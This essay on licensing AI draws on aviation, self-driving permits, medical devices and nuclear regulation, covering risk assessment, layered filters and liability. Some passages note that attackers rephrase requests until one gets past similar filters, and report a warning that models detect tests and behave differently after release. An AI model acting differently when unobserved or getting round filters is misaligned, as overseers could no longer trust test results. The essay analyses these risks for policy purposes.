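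Werner and colleagues write that aviation does not yet have a certification process for AI-based systems. EASA has so far issued guidance for systems that assist people or share tasks with them, and has left fully autonomous systems for later.

Experts also struggle to write complete domains. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the range of each parameter from the relations between parameters. An engineer can easily write down the range of an aircraft's landing speeds, but the safe speed on a given day depends on the weather and visibility, and such dependencies can be almost impossible to specify in advance.

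They propose deriving the domain from recorded data instead. Each operating condition becomes a point *x*, whose coordinates are measurements such as speed and altitude. Around every recorded point that belongs to the domain, the method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ(*x*), which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines the functions:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − αₙ(*x*))

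A new condition counts as inside the domain if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. For example, if two recorded points each contribute 0.6 and the others contribute nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. The developers choose the threshold by testing known good conditions that they held back and deciding how many of those they are willing to exclude by mistake. Conditions known to be outside must score below a stricter limit, and the method narrows the nearby functions until they do. A machine can run this test while it operates, but only where numbers can describe the conditions that matter.

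### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI proposes three licences. The compute licence would bind the data centre, the training licence the model's developer, and the application licence whoever builds a product on the model.

Suppose a hospital supplier wants to sell a tool that summarises radiology reports, which are radiologists' written findings from scans. The supplier rents a model from a large developer that holds a training licence and trained the model in a data centre with a compute licence. Neither licence allows the supplier to sell the tool. To do so, the supplier must declare a purpose (summarising reports) and a sector (health care), and obtain any approval the health regulator requires.

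ControlAI wants both approvals because, as a footnote in its brief explains, a company might otherwise develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use in one sector. A health regulator shown a summarising tool, for example, would have no reason to ask about the model's other abilities. With the application licence, a central regulator would know which model each product uses and could treat every new purpose as a new application. It would also check modifications to approved models, especially those that make a model more capable. An expert board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application.

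The application licence defines a use by its purpose and sector, which is much less specific than the operational design domain in California's permit. "Summarising reports in health care" could describe a tool for radiologists or an app that tells patients what their scans mean. The brief gives the regulator power to set standards for deployment and monitoring, but it doesn't specify how precise a declared purpose must be, what evidence must support it or what the product should do when someone tries to use it for something else.

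### Khlaaf's argument for bounding general models

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) supplies much of the missing detail, though it does not propose a licence. Khlaaf wrote it at Trail of Bits, a security company, as guidance for developers and auditors. She starts from safety engineers' definition of safety, under which a system is safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm, so evidence that a model follows its makers' wishes does not show that it is safe.

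Engineers assess a risk by how likely a hazard is and how severe the harm would be. Both depend on what people use the system for. If a model leaves out a sentence when it summarises a film review, it does little harm, but the same omission from a pathology report could delay cancer treatment. Khlaaf argues that auditors cannot feasibly assess a model's risks from its general properties alone, because it has too many possible uses. She would therefore assess the risks of each intended use separately.

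Her precedent is type certification in aviation, in which a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for all purposes. She thinks that requiring a general model to be evaluated on every conceivable task first would contradict established safety practice.

Khlaaf adapts the operational design domain to AI with five categories. The first, application, includes 17 sample areas, from conservation to law. The second covers everyone involved, including people whose data the model uses and people it makes judgements about. The third, which she calls the vector, covers the routes by which harm can arise, such as training data, sensors and connections to other software. The last two are the personal characteristics that discrimination law typically protects and the assets at stake, such as data and money. Assessors must consider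 every category, even one that appears to carry no risk.

She asks for particular care over the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to check or correct the system. Companies often mention this person to reassure customers without saying what he or she does. A doctor provides a real check by comparing each summary with the full report, but not by reading the summary alone for ten seconds.

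Khlaaf acknowledges that the method has limits. Engineers have no established way to quantify new kinds of failure in machine learning, which makes it hard to say how much risk is tolerable. Many techniques for gaining confidence in ordinary software do not carry over, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Assessors can use a defined domain to identify which failures to look for, but not to decide how many to accept. Reactor regulators have spent decades on the problem of how many failures to accept.

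An American government agency asked whether accountability practices could work without legal standards. Trail of Bits replied that such practices could only help to assess claims that someone had already specified. This favours licensing because a licence would force a company to specify its claims and would make it answerable for them.

### A worked example: summarising radiology reports

The invented licence below applies these ideas to the hospital supplier's product.

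| Term | Permitted | Outside the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Doctors at named hospitals, through their staff accounts | Patients, insurers and the general public |
| Inputs | Signed reports in English on adult chest and abdominal CT scans, taken from the hospital's record system | Scan images, unsigned drafts, children's reports and pasted text |
| Outputs | A short summary, with each statement linked to its source sentence | New diagnoses, treatment advice and rankings of urgency |
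| Tools | Read-only access to the report that the doctor has opened | Web search, other patients' records and running code |
| Actions | Displaying the summary beside the full report | Changing records, sending messages and ordering tests |

The supplier would gather evidence in stages, as a car company does. It could first run the product on old reports from each hospital and have radiologists check the summaries for missing findings, invented findings and errors such as writing "left" for "right", and count them. It could then run the product on new reports without showing anyone the summaries. After that, a small group of doctors could use them. The tests would have to cover every kind of report in the licence, because good results on chest scans would not count as evidence for abdominal scans.

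Ordinary software can detect most departures from the licence. The record system contains data on who has logged in, how old the patient is, which scan the report describes and whether a radiologist has signed it. If any of these falls outside the licence, the product shows the full report without a summary. This fallback is unusually safe, because the doctor then works as she did before the product existed. By contrast, a car that stops on a freeway is still in some danger, and an AI agent that stops halfway through changing a patient's prescriptions might leave the record in a worse state than if it had never begun.

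Boundary checks would not catch a fluent summary that omits a small tumour mentioned in an ordinary report, so the monitoring duties have to deal with such errors. The supplier would keep a record of inputs, outputs and refusals, and radiologists would compare a random sample of summaries with the full reports every month. The supplier would have to tell the regulator promptly if an error affected a patient's care, and suspend the product for any type of scan where serious omissions exceeded an agreed rate. It would also have to check whether doctors still opened the full reports, because if they stopped, the product would in practice have a different use from the one the regulator approved.

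California's list of amendments is a good template for deciding when the supplier needs a new licence. The supplier would need one to add new kinds of user or report, languages, tools or actions, or to drop a restriction. It would need one to sell the same summaries to patients, even with the same model and reports, because a patient is much less likely than a doctor to notice an error.

A licence should treat model updates more strictly than California treats updates to driving software. The state requires an amended permit for a new make or model of car, but it does not list ordinary software updates among the changes that need one. A developer that offers a language model through an API can replace it overnight without changing the product's interface, and the supplier's test results would then apply to a model no longer in use. The licence should therefore name the model version, and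 a replacement should at least trigger new tests. Under ControlAI's rule, a replacement with significantly greater capabilities could not receive automatic approval, even if the declared purpose stayed the same.

### Intended use in medicine

American medical-device law already ties permission to purpose. A device's intended use is what the company responsible for its labelling objectively intends it to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer this from the company's claims, the device's design and the circumstances of its sale. A company with clearance for one use generally needs a new clearance for a major change of use, or for a change to the device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 companies have also been able to submit a plan of future changes and, once the FDA accepts it, make those changes without a new application. A similar plan could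 spare the radiology supplier a full application for each small update of its model. The EU's AI Act relies on a related idea, "intended purpose".

The rule for medical devices mainly binds the seller. A doctor may generally use a lawfully sold device for a purpose that the FDA never reviewed, but the company may not promote it for that purpose. California goes further with self-driving cars by requiring manufacturers to certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside their defined operating domain. Software, unlike a scalpel, can often be built to block unapproved users or files, so an AI licence could reasonably adopt the stricter rule.

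Intended use is also a weak test for general-purpose models. A company that sells a chatbot for general assistance and makes no medical claims is not ordinarily selling a medical device, even if thousands of doctors paste reports into it. American law also excludes some software that supports clinicians, provided it does not analyse images and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The radiology product displays the full report next to each summary, so it might well fall outside device regulation. ControlAI's scheme would cover both products, because a company would need an application licence for anything it built on a licensed model, whatever it claimed in its advertising.

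### Can anyone list the conditions of language?

Critics can object that this approach works for cars because roads have properties that a regulator can list. A user can ask a language model anything, in any words and for reasons that the model cannot detect. The same question about a drug's lethal dose may come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. No developer can test a model "throughout" such a domain, and no sensor can detect that a conversation has left it. The method of Christensen and colleagues needs conditions that numbers can describe, and a user's purpose is much harder to measure than speed or altitude.

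Khlaaf replies that the product is what should be assessed. The radiology supplier does not need to list everything its model could discuss, because doctors at named hospitals can only open a report and receive a summary. They have nowhere to type a question. The hospital's software enforces the limits on users, tools and actions without having to interpret the text. The hybrid design for ACAS X follows the same principle, since its engineers do not rely on the neural network to be right every time.

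The reply is convincing for products like this one, though their inputs can still contain some open-ended language. A radiology report usually includes the patient's history in free text, and may repeat a question from the referring doctor, such as whether to operate. If the model answered that question, an input within the licence would have produced an output outside it. Linking each of the model's statements to a source sentence would expose many such answers, but whether developers can reliably prevent them depends on how well technical protections hold up.

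The reply is much weaker for general chatbots and agents, because their customers are paying for breadth. If a company could declare "general assistance" as its purpose and "all sectors" as its sector, it would satisfy the wording of ControlAI's brief and give the regulator almost nothing to test. If the regulator refused such declarations, it would in effect ban general assistants. A workable licence for these systems would probably have to limit access and actions instead of topics. For example, a regulator could allow a coding agent to change files in one project but forbid it to reach the internet or publish software without a person's approval. Such limits are much easier to check than a declared purpose, but they would not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions that a person then carries out by hand.

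## What does reactor licensing teach about proving AI safe?

Before licensing an AI product, a regulator would have to decide how rare its failures must be, and the company would have to show that they are rare enough. Nuclear regulators have worked on both problems since the 1970s. They review a reactor at length before it runs, limit and inspect its operation while it runs, and use a method to estimate the frequency of accidents too rare to observe.

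### How a reactor gets permission to run

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the American procedure. An applicant submits a safety analysis report, which covers the design, the site, hypothetical accidents, and the features that would prevent them or limit the damage. NRC staff check the report against the regulations. They look at earthquakes, the surrounding population, emergency plans and the company's technical competence to run a plant, and they write their own evaluation. An independent group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then reviews the application and reports to the commissioners. The law also requires a public hearing before construction, and outsiders can ask to take part as full parties.

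The documents must give what the NRC calls "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. This is a demanding test, but it doesn't require zero risk. A combined licence to build and operate also lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform on the finished plant, and the results that count as a pass. The company can operate the plant only after the NRC has verified those results.

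British regulators ask for a safety case. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, draws on the principles of British nuclear regulation to argue that a safety case exists to show that the people making a decision understand the risks well enough to take responsibility for it. He worries that engineers increasingly produce coherent documents that nobody fully understands, and that automated drafting will make this worse. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, raise the same worry about nuclear companies that use language models to draft licensing papers, because engineers come to understand a plant partly by writing its safety case. An AI developer that used one model to write the safety case for the next would have the same problem to a greater degree, because its engineers would do none of the writing.

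The licence also limits how the plant runs. It sets physical limits, such as a maximum pressure in the cooling system, and requires certain equipment to be ready for use. If an emergency diesel generator breaks down, the operator must repair it within a fixed time, often 72 hours, or shut the reactor down, even if the grid is supplying all the power the plant needs. An AI equivalent might require a developer to suspend its agents within hours if the system that monitors them stopped working, even if no agent had misbehaved.

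Several physical barriers separate the radioactive material from the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes of the cooling system, and the containment building. Emergency cooling and backup power protect these barriers. Engineers call this defence in depth. Guerra and Khlaaf trace it to a 1973 report for the NRC's predecessor. The report also set out the idea of a design-basis accident, one that a plant must be able to withstand without harm to people or the environment.

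Once the reactor is running, the NRC stations inspectors at the plant. Operators have long had to report a declared emergency within an hour and send written reports on many lesser failures within 60 days. Other plants with the same pump or valve can then check their own. The reports also give engineers the failure rates they need to estimate the risk of an accident.

### Why testing alone cannot prove it

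The NRC's benchmark for a reactor is no more than one core-damage event, in which the fuel overheats and begins to fail, per 10,000 years of operation. The benchmark guides the regulator's decisions but is not itself a legal limit. Core damage does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant. When part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

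Suppose a company wanted to prove from operating experience alone that its design met the benchmark. If core damage happens at a rate of λ per reactor-year, the probability of seeing none in *T* reactor-years is e^(−λ*T*). For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ, that probability must be 0.05 or less:

e^(−λ*T*) ≤ 0.05, so *T* ≥ ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

If λ is 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a failure. A fleet of 100 identical reactors would take 300 years to accumulate that many. One core-damage event during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years, and a major design change would in principle reset the count to zero. All the world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, across many different designs. Several have melted down, including three at Fukushima in 2011.

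Engineers therefore break an accident into smaller events that happen often enough to measure. Pumps, valves and generators fail regularly in ordinary service, so engineers know their failure rates well enough to use them. They can trace each path from a small fault to a damaged core, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results. Guerra and Khlaaf date this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chances of core damage, a release from containment, and illness or death among people exposed.

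### Two barriers and a shared cause

A simple case shows both the power of the method and its main weakness. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once every ten years on average, a frequency of 0.1 a year. Two protective systems can each prevent the loss of power from damaging the core, and each fails once in every 100 times that the plant needs it. If their failures are independent, the frequency of core damage by this path is

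0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both at once, such as a flood, a faulty batch of parts or the same mistake in maintenance. The probability of a shared failure is a tenth of 0.01, or 0.001. Each system also fails on its own with a probability of 0.009. The probability that both fail is then about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108, and core damage happens at

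0.1 × 0.00108 = 0.000108 a year, or about once in 9,000 years.

The risk is about eleven times higher, although neither system has become less reliable. The risk from this path alone now exceeds the benchmark for the whole reactor. If the shared cause always disables every barrier, the same arithmetic shows the effect of various improvements.

| Number of barriers | Each fails | Share of failures in common | Core damage by this path |
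|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 time in 100 | None | Once in 100,000 years |
| Two | 1 time in 100 | A tenth | Once in about 9,000 years |
| Three | 1 time in 100 | A tenth | Once in about 10,000 years |
| Two | 1 time in 200 | A tenth | Once in about 19,000 years |
| Two | 1 time in 100 | A hundredth | Once in about 50,000 years |

A third barrier of the same kind adds almost nothing, because the shared cause disables it too. Reducing what the barriers have in common helps far more, which is why many plants have a steam-driven cooling pump as well as electric ones.

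Real accidents have followed this pattern. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators, which were meant to back one another up. At Three Mile Island, the shared cause was human. After some fairly minor equipment failed, the operators, who lacked both the information and the training to see what was happening, deliberately suspended their most essential safety system.

The 1975 study had rated that type of accident among the most probable. But its equipment data were uncertain, it left out causes such as earthquakes and ageing, and the NRC had moved away from it before the accident. Guerra and Khlaaf explain that Three Mile Island restored confidence in the study's method and also showed that engineers could not estimate a plant's risk from its hardware alone. Since then, regulators judging whether an operator is fit to run a plant have also considered its safety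 culture, meaning its habits of putting safety first and learning from mistakes.

### Layers built from similar models

AI developers also use layers of protection. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add separate filters to screen users' requests and the model's answers, and use another model to monitor agents for misconduct. If two such layers each missed one dangerous request in 100 and failed independently, together they would miss one in 10,000.

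However, the layers are often language models themselves, trained on much of the same text by similar methods, and some may be copies of the same underlying model. A request in an unusual code that gets past one layer may well get past the next. If a tenth of their failures are shared, the two layers together miss about eleven dangerous requests in 10,000. The reactor in the example needs its barriers once in ten years, but a popular AI service might receive a million dangerous requests a year. About 1,080 of those would get through, instead of the 100 expected if the layers failed independently.

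Attackers weaken the comparison further. A storm that cuts off the grid is no more likely to come when both generators are broken, but a person who wants a forbidden answer can rephrase the question until one version gets past the filter, then publish the method. The filter therefore has no fixed failure rate, such as one in 100 demands, because the rate depends on who is asking and how long they keep trying.

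Developers can still use the reactor engineers' remedy. They can measure how often two layers fail together by running the same attacks against each one separately and counting how many defeat both. They can also add layers of a different kind, such as software that blocks an agent's internet access or a person who must approve payments. These don't share a language model's weaknesses, though people make mistakes when they are tired. A safety case should not get credit for multiplying the failure rates of several similar models unless it includes evidence of how often they fail together.

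### The case for borrowing the methods

Khlaaf, who accuses AI companies of using the nuclear comparison selectively, believes nuclear safety engineering can be applied to AI. She cites the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, to which a small software bug contributed, as evidence that minor faults in ordinary software can cascade. She writes that nuclear-level methods for assessing hardware, software and data already exist, and that AI companies could adopt them for high-risk applications at any time.

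Yet she opposes a general licence for AI. AI systems consist of the same kinds of components as other software, so she expects a broad licensing scheme would impede computing as a whole and reserve its basic building blocks for a privileged few. Her objection is strong against a scheme like ControlAI's, which would license every product built on a model, but weaker against one that applies only to the few companies that can afford the largest training runs.

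*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme of that narrower kind. It calls for approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experimental evidence. The scheme is based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. Before a training run above a large compute threshold, a developer would need authorisation, and would have to describe the model, estimate how its capabilities will progress, and show that agreed safety and security measures are in place. While the model trains, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to test each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. A model that passes receives a deployment card that states the conditions for its use and the measures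 that must continue after release.

The list of requirements resembles the tests and acceptance criteria in an NRC combined licence, but the proposal has no agreed content for it. Two of the five main challenges it lists are writing requirements that are specific and complete, and designing experiments that reliably show that they are met. The others are unauthorised use, including inside the company; the crudeness of a compute threshold; and the burden on American innovation.

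*Certified Safe* supports its choice of model by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, which it puts at two deaths since 2010. That count excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified while relying heavily on Boeing's own engineers. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers' expertise at least as much.

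Support has also come from inside the industry. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" around frontier releases (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He also wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI grows more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

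Robinson's point is about people as much as models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes him blaming recent incidents on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He wants enough layers and planning that an occasional human error cannot lead to disaster. Reactor operators learned much the same lesson from Three Mile Island, and an AI company could apply it without any theory of how its models work.

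Companies could also act without waiting for governments. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another" and cites the nuclear industry as an example of successful self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from other plants to inspect each member. The utilities cooperated because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor, and because most were regional monopolies that lost nothing by helping one another.

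AI companies share the first incentive but not the second. Bhardwaj says that if one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, so being a hostage can also mean having to race. Such companies will probably be more willing to share information about incidents than to delay a product on the advice of a competitor's inspectors. OpenAI did shelve the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But OpenAI had written those tests and could have launched anyway, whereas a reactor operator needs someone else's permission.

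### What reactor engineers know and AI developers do not

Reactor engineers can use physical theory to calculate how fast a core heats up without cooling, check the calculation on a test rig, and reject a design that has too little safety margin. AI developers completely understand the arithmetic inside a model, since they wrote the program that performs it, but they cannot calculate from it how the model will respond to a request nobody has tried.

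Engineers assessing AI also lack the failure data that reactor engineers have. Valves have a record of use in thousands of plants and factories, and their designs change little from year to year. Language models have no standard parts with known failure rates, and developers replace whole models every few months, so much of what engineers learn about one model's failures may be out of date by the time they learn it.

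This is a serious objection to putting a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe, but not to the rest of the method. The Reactor Safety Study also had poor data, but it correctly identified the kind of accident to fear. Engineers who trace the paths to an accident can find a missing barrier or a shared cause of failure before they know any probabilities. *Certified Safe*'s authorisation process would benefit from this kind of analysis even if the regulator refused to accept a single overall figure for the risk.

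Cheap testing does give AI developers one large advantage. Nobody can run a reactor for 30,000 years, but a company can put three million prompts to a model. By the same arithmetic, three million tests without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails less than once in a million prompts of the same kind. The result holds only if the test prompts resemble what users will ask, if someone can recognise a failure in the answers, and if the company sells the model it tested.

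It also holds only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models at OpenAI. The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026) reports his warning that models are getting better at detecting tests, and so may behave differently after release. A relief valve works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. If a model can detect tests, three million clean results may show only how it behaves in tests, and another million would not help. Other evidence would be needed, such as monitoring in real use, tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or examination of its internal workings.

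### Being able to do something and doing it every time

Most published AI scores measure what a model can do at its best. A reactor regulator cares more about how often a system fails at a task it can perform, such as an emergency pump failing to pump. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to measure this difference between capability and reliability in language models. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

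The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They reached 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough, so they could solve every kind of problem in the test. When they had to be right on repeated runs and on all the variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

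The benchmark makes models look somewhat less reliable than a random sample of easy questions would, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception also accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a product that only reads text, like the radiology tool described earlier, might do considerably better. Even so, a failure rate of 2 to 4 percent is higher than that of the barriers in the worked example, which failed on 1 percent of demands and needed a second barrier behind them.

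The test covers only single questions and answers, but agents take many steps, and errors can accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes completes 20 steps without an error only about 54 percent of the time. Real agents often notice and repair their errors, so this is too pessimistic as a forecast. Still, the calculation shows why a regulator should ask how reliably the product, as sold, completes the whole task instead of inferring this from the score on each step.

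A licence needs two kinds of measurement. Testers should use a model's best result over many attempts to judge whether it could help someone make a weapon, because an attacker needs only one success. They should count failures to judge whether a protection holds, or whether a medical summary can be trusted not to omit a tumour. A developer that reports an average for either will understate the risk.

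### Did regulation stifle nuclear power?

Opponents of licensing argue that regulators made nuclear power so slow and expensive that countries burned coal instead, which kills far more people per unit of electricity. If they are right, AI licensing could also do more harm than the accidents it prevents.

Reactor licensing reviews have been slow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which advocates for advanced reactors, cites NRC estimates that even a good application takes three to four years for a combined licence on a new design, and six to seven by the two-step route. It argues that reviews of newer and simpler designs should take one to three years, because long reviews deter investors and customers.

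The evidence from construction costs is more mixed. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, compares costs in several countries. American costs rose steeply over time, but South Korean costs fell throughout the country's building programme, even though South Korea also licenses its reactors. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, attributes more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as labour supervision. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of that increase.

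These studies show that safety rules alone did not make reactors unaffordable. But some of the extra supervision was probably there to satisfy regulators, and rule changes in the 1970s added to costs by forcing companies to rebuild parts of plants already under construction. The newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, had a certified design and received their licences in 2012. They still came into service about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, largely because of construction problems and unfinished engineering.

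The critics particularly object to American radiation protection rules, which rest on the linear no-threshold model. This model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. At the usual estimate of about 5 percent extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert, a dose of one millisievert to each of 100,000 people would cause five deaths, far too few to detect among the tens of thousands who would die of cancer anyway. The model is the basis for the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit.

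Critics say that the evidence of harm below 100 millisieverts is weak, that cells repair small amounts of damage, and that ideology influenced the model's adoption in the 1950s. A presidential order of May 2025 called for the NRC to reconsider both the model and the rule. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the main international bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence, including the studies the critics prefer, and kept the model. Some research suggests that low doses are more dangerous than the model predicts. None of the alternatives has robust human data at low doses, and the order proposed no scientifically supported replacement.

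They make a good case for keeping the model until a better one exists. But the model only estimates the size of a risk, and someone still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. A regulator can accept that a millisievert carries some risk and still decide that another million dollars of shielding is not worthwhile. Much of the dispute over cost is about how to interpret the word "reasonably", which research on low doses cannot settle. AI regulators would face the same problem without a dose model to estimate the risk.

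Guerra and Khlaaf both favour nuclear power. In the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says of nuclear energy that "it's safe because we make it safe", through licensing and learning from what goes wrong. They fear that AI companies' demand for electricity is now weakening the regime that supporters of AI licensing cite as a model. They object to the White House's increased control over the NRC, which had been independent, and to the order's 18-month deadline for deciding on a new reactor, regardless of the reactor's safety record.

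Some of this acceleration looks harmless. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews and better management with cutting up to eight months from construction permit reviews under existing law. An October 2026 rule is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year, whereas they often used to take several. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), hearings will run alongside the technical review rather than after it, and the standards for a licence will stay the same.

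The NRC has gone further by adopting a rule that lets commercial applicants rely on earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that departments with an interest in speed should make such judgements. In July 2026 the commission also proposed a 553-page revision, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly its most consequential licensing reform in a generation. Anyone who proposes "nuclear-style" licensing for AI should therefore say which version of nuclear licensing they mean.

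For AI, the lesson about moving requirements is probably the most useful. A developer spends most of the money on a frontier model before release, as a utility does on a plant before it sells any power. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator write the requirements for deployment during training. This would let the regulator respond to surprising capabilities, but it could also change the rules halfway through an expensive run. A regulator could instead fix the general requirements before training and allow additions only for dangers that it specifies in advance. The length of the review matters too, because a frontier model earns much of its revenue in its first few months. A reactor may run for 60 years, so a three-year review is a small part of its life, but even a one-year review of AI models would in practice stop developers from selling their latest ones.

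### Who pays after an accident

Nuclear law also decides in advance who will pay for an accident. In 1957 private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident because they had no record from which to price it. Manufacturers would not build reactors without cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act now requires the operator of each large plant to buy about 500 million dollars of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly 160 million dollars for each of its reactors, which brings the total to around 16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would decide whether to compensate victims further.

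The law directs claims to the operator's cover even if a supplier was at fault, so victims do not have to work out which company made the faulty part. In a serious accident, the operator also gives up many of its usual legal defences. Each company may have to pay for an accident at another's plant, so all of them have a financial reason to care how the others behave. The industry's insurer has strengthened this incentive by considering the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' ratings when setting premiums.

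The liability cap is controversial because it subsidizes operators, who do not pay to insure against the worst accidents, and weakens their incentive to prevent them. Japan sets no limit on an operator's liability, and compensation after Fukushima has passed ten trillion yen, several times the American pool. But the operator could not pay that much itself, so the Japanese government had to keep it solvent for compensation to continue.

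Cristian Trout proposes a version for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers would carry strict but limited liability for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, no one else would be liable for them, and insurance would be compulsory. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter rules, as they have in nuclear power. Aguirre's scheme has no comparable cap and would let victims recover from any responsible party. It gives developers a stronger reason for caution until the damage exceeds everything they own. Beyond that point, greater liability has no further effect, and compulsory insurance does more for the victims.

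An AI pool would be harder to build than the nuclear one. The United States has more than 90 power reactors to share the cost of an accident, but only a handful of frontier developers. Five companies paying 160 million dollars each would raise only 800 million, so each would have to promise far more to match the nuclear pool. Investigators can usually find the source of a radiation leak, but harm from AI may involve a model from one company, an application from another and a user who ignored both companies' rules. Insurers would also worry that a single flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day.

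## What do nuclear weapons controls teach about dividing permitted from forbidden AI?

The people who first tried to control nuclear weapons had to decide which nuclear work countries and companies should be allowed to do at all, whereas a reactor regulator assumes that a plant may run and asks how to run it safely. In January 1946 the US secretary of state gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee's board of consultants did most of the thinking. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led the board, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The State Department published their conclusions in March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

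### The line drawn in 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considered control feasible because nobody could make nuclear explosives or power on a large scale without uranium. It says the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if clay or iron could be used instead.

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could be subtly changed to solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb. The problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning the plutonium or uranium-235 into a weapon. Uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium were all dangerous, although they also had peaceful uses. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run them. Countries and companies could get licences for safe activities, such as medical work with radioactive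 tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors running on material that the authority had made unsuitable for bombs.

The consultants considered letting countries do dangerous work under inspection, and rejected it. They concluded that if a country could run a plutonium-producing reactor for heat and power alone, "no system of inspection" could offer reasonable security against its using the plutonium for war. International ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the authority may enrich uranium, any other enrichment plant is a violation, and nobody has to prove what its owners intended. A ban on large AI training runs has the same advantage, because an unreported run is a violation whatever the developer wanted the model for.

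The consultants also rejected a complete monopoly, because it would disrupt so much industry that countries might never agree to it. Forethought's proposal, which gives the most dangerous AI work to an international project and leaves everything else to private companies, closely follows their plan. The consultants admitted that the line between safe and dangerous was not sharp and would have to move as knowledge grew.

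### The hope of spoiling the material

The plan could allow private power reactors only because the consultants believed that fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, could be "denatured". This meant mixing in isotopes, atoms of the same element with a different weight, that would make the material useless for bombs but still good for power. Time magazine remarked in 1946 that the whole plan's effectiveness depended on this.

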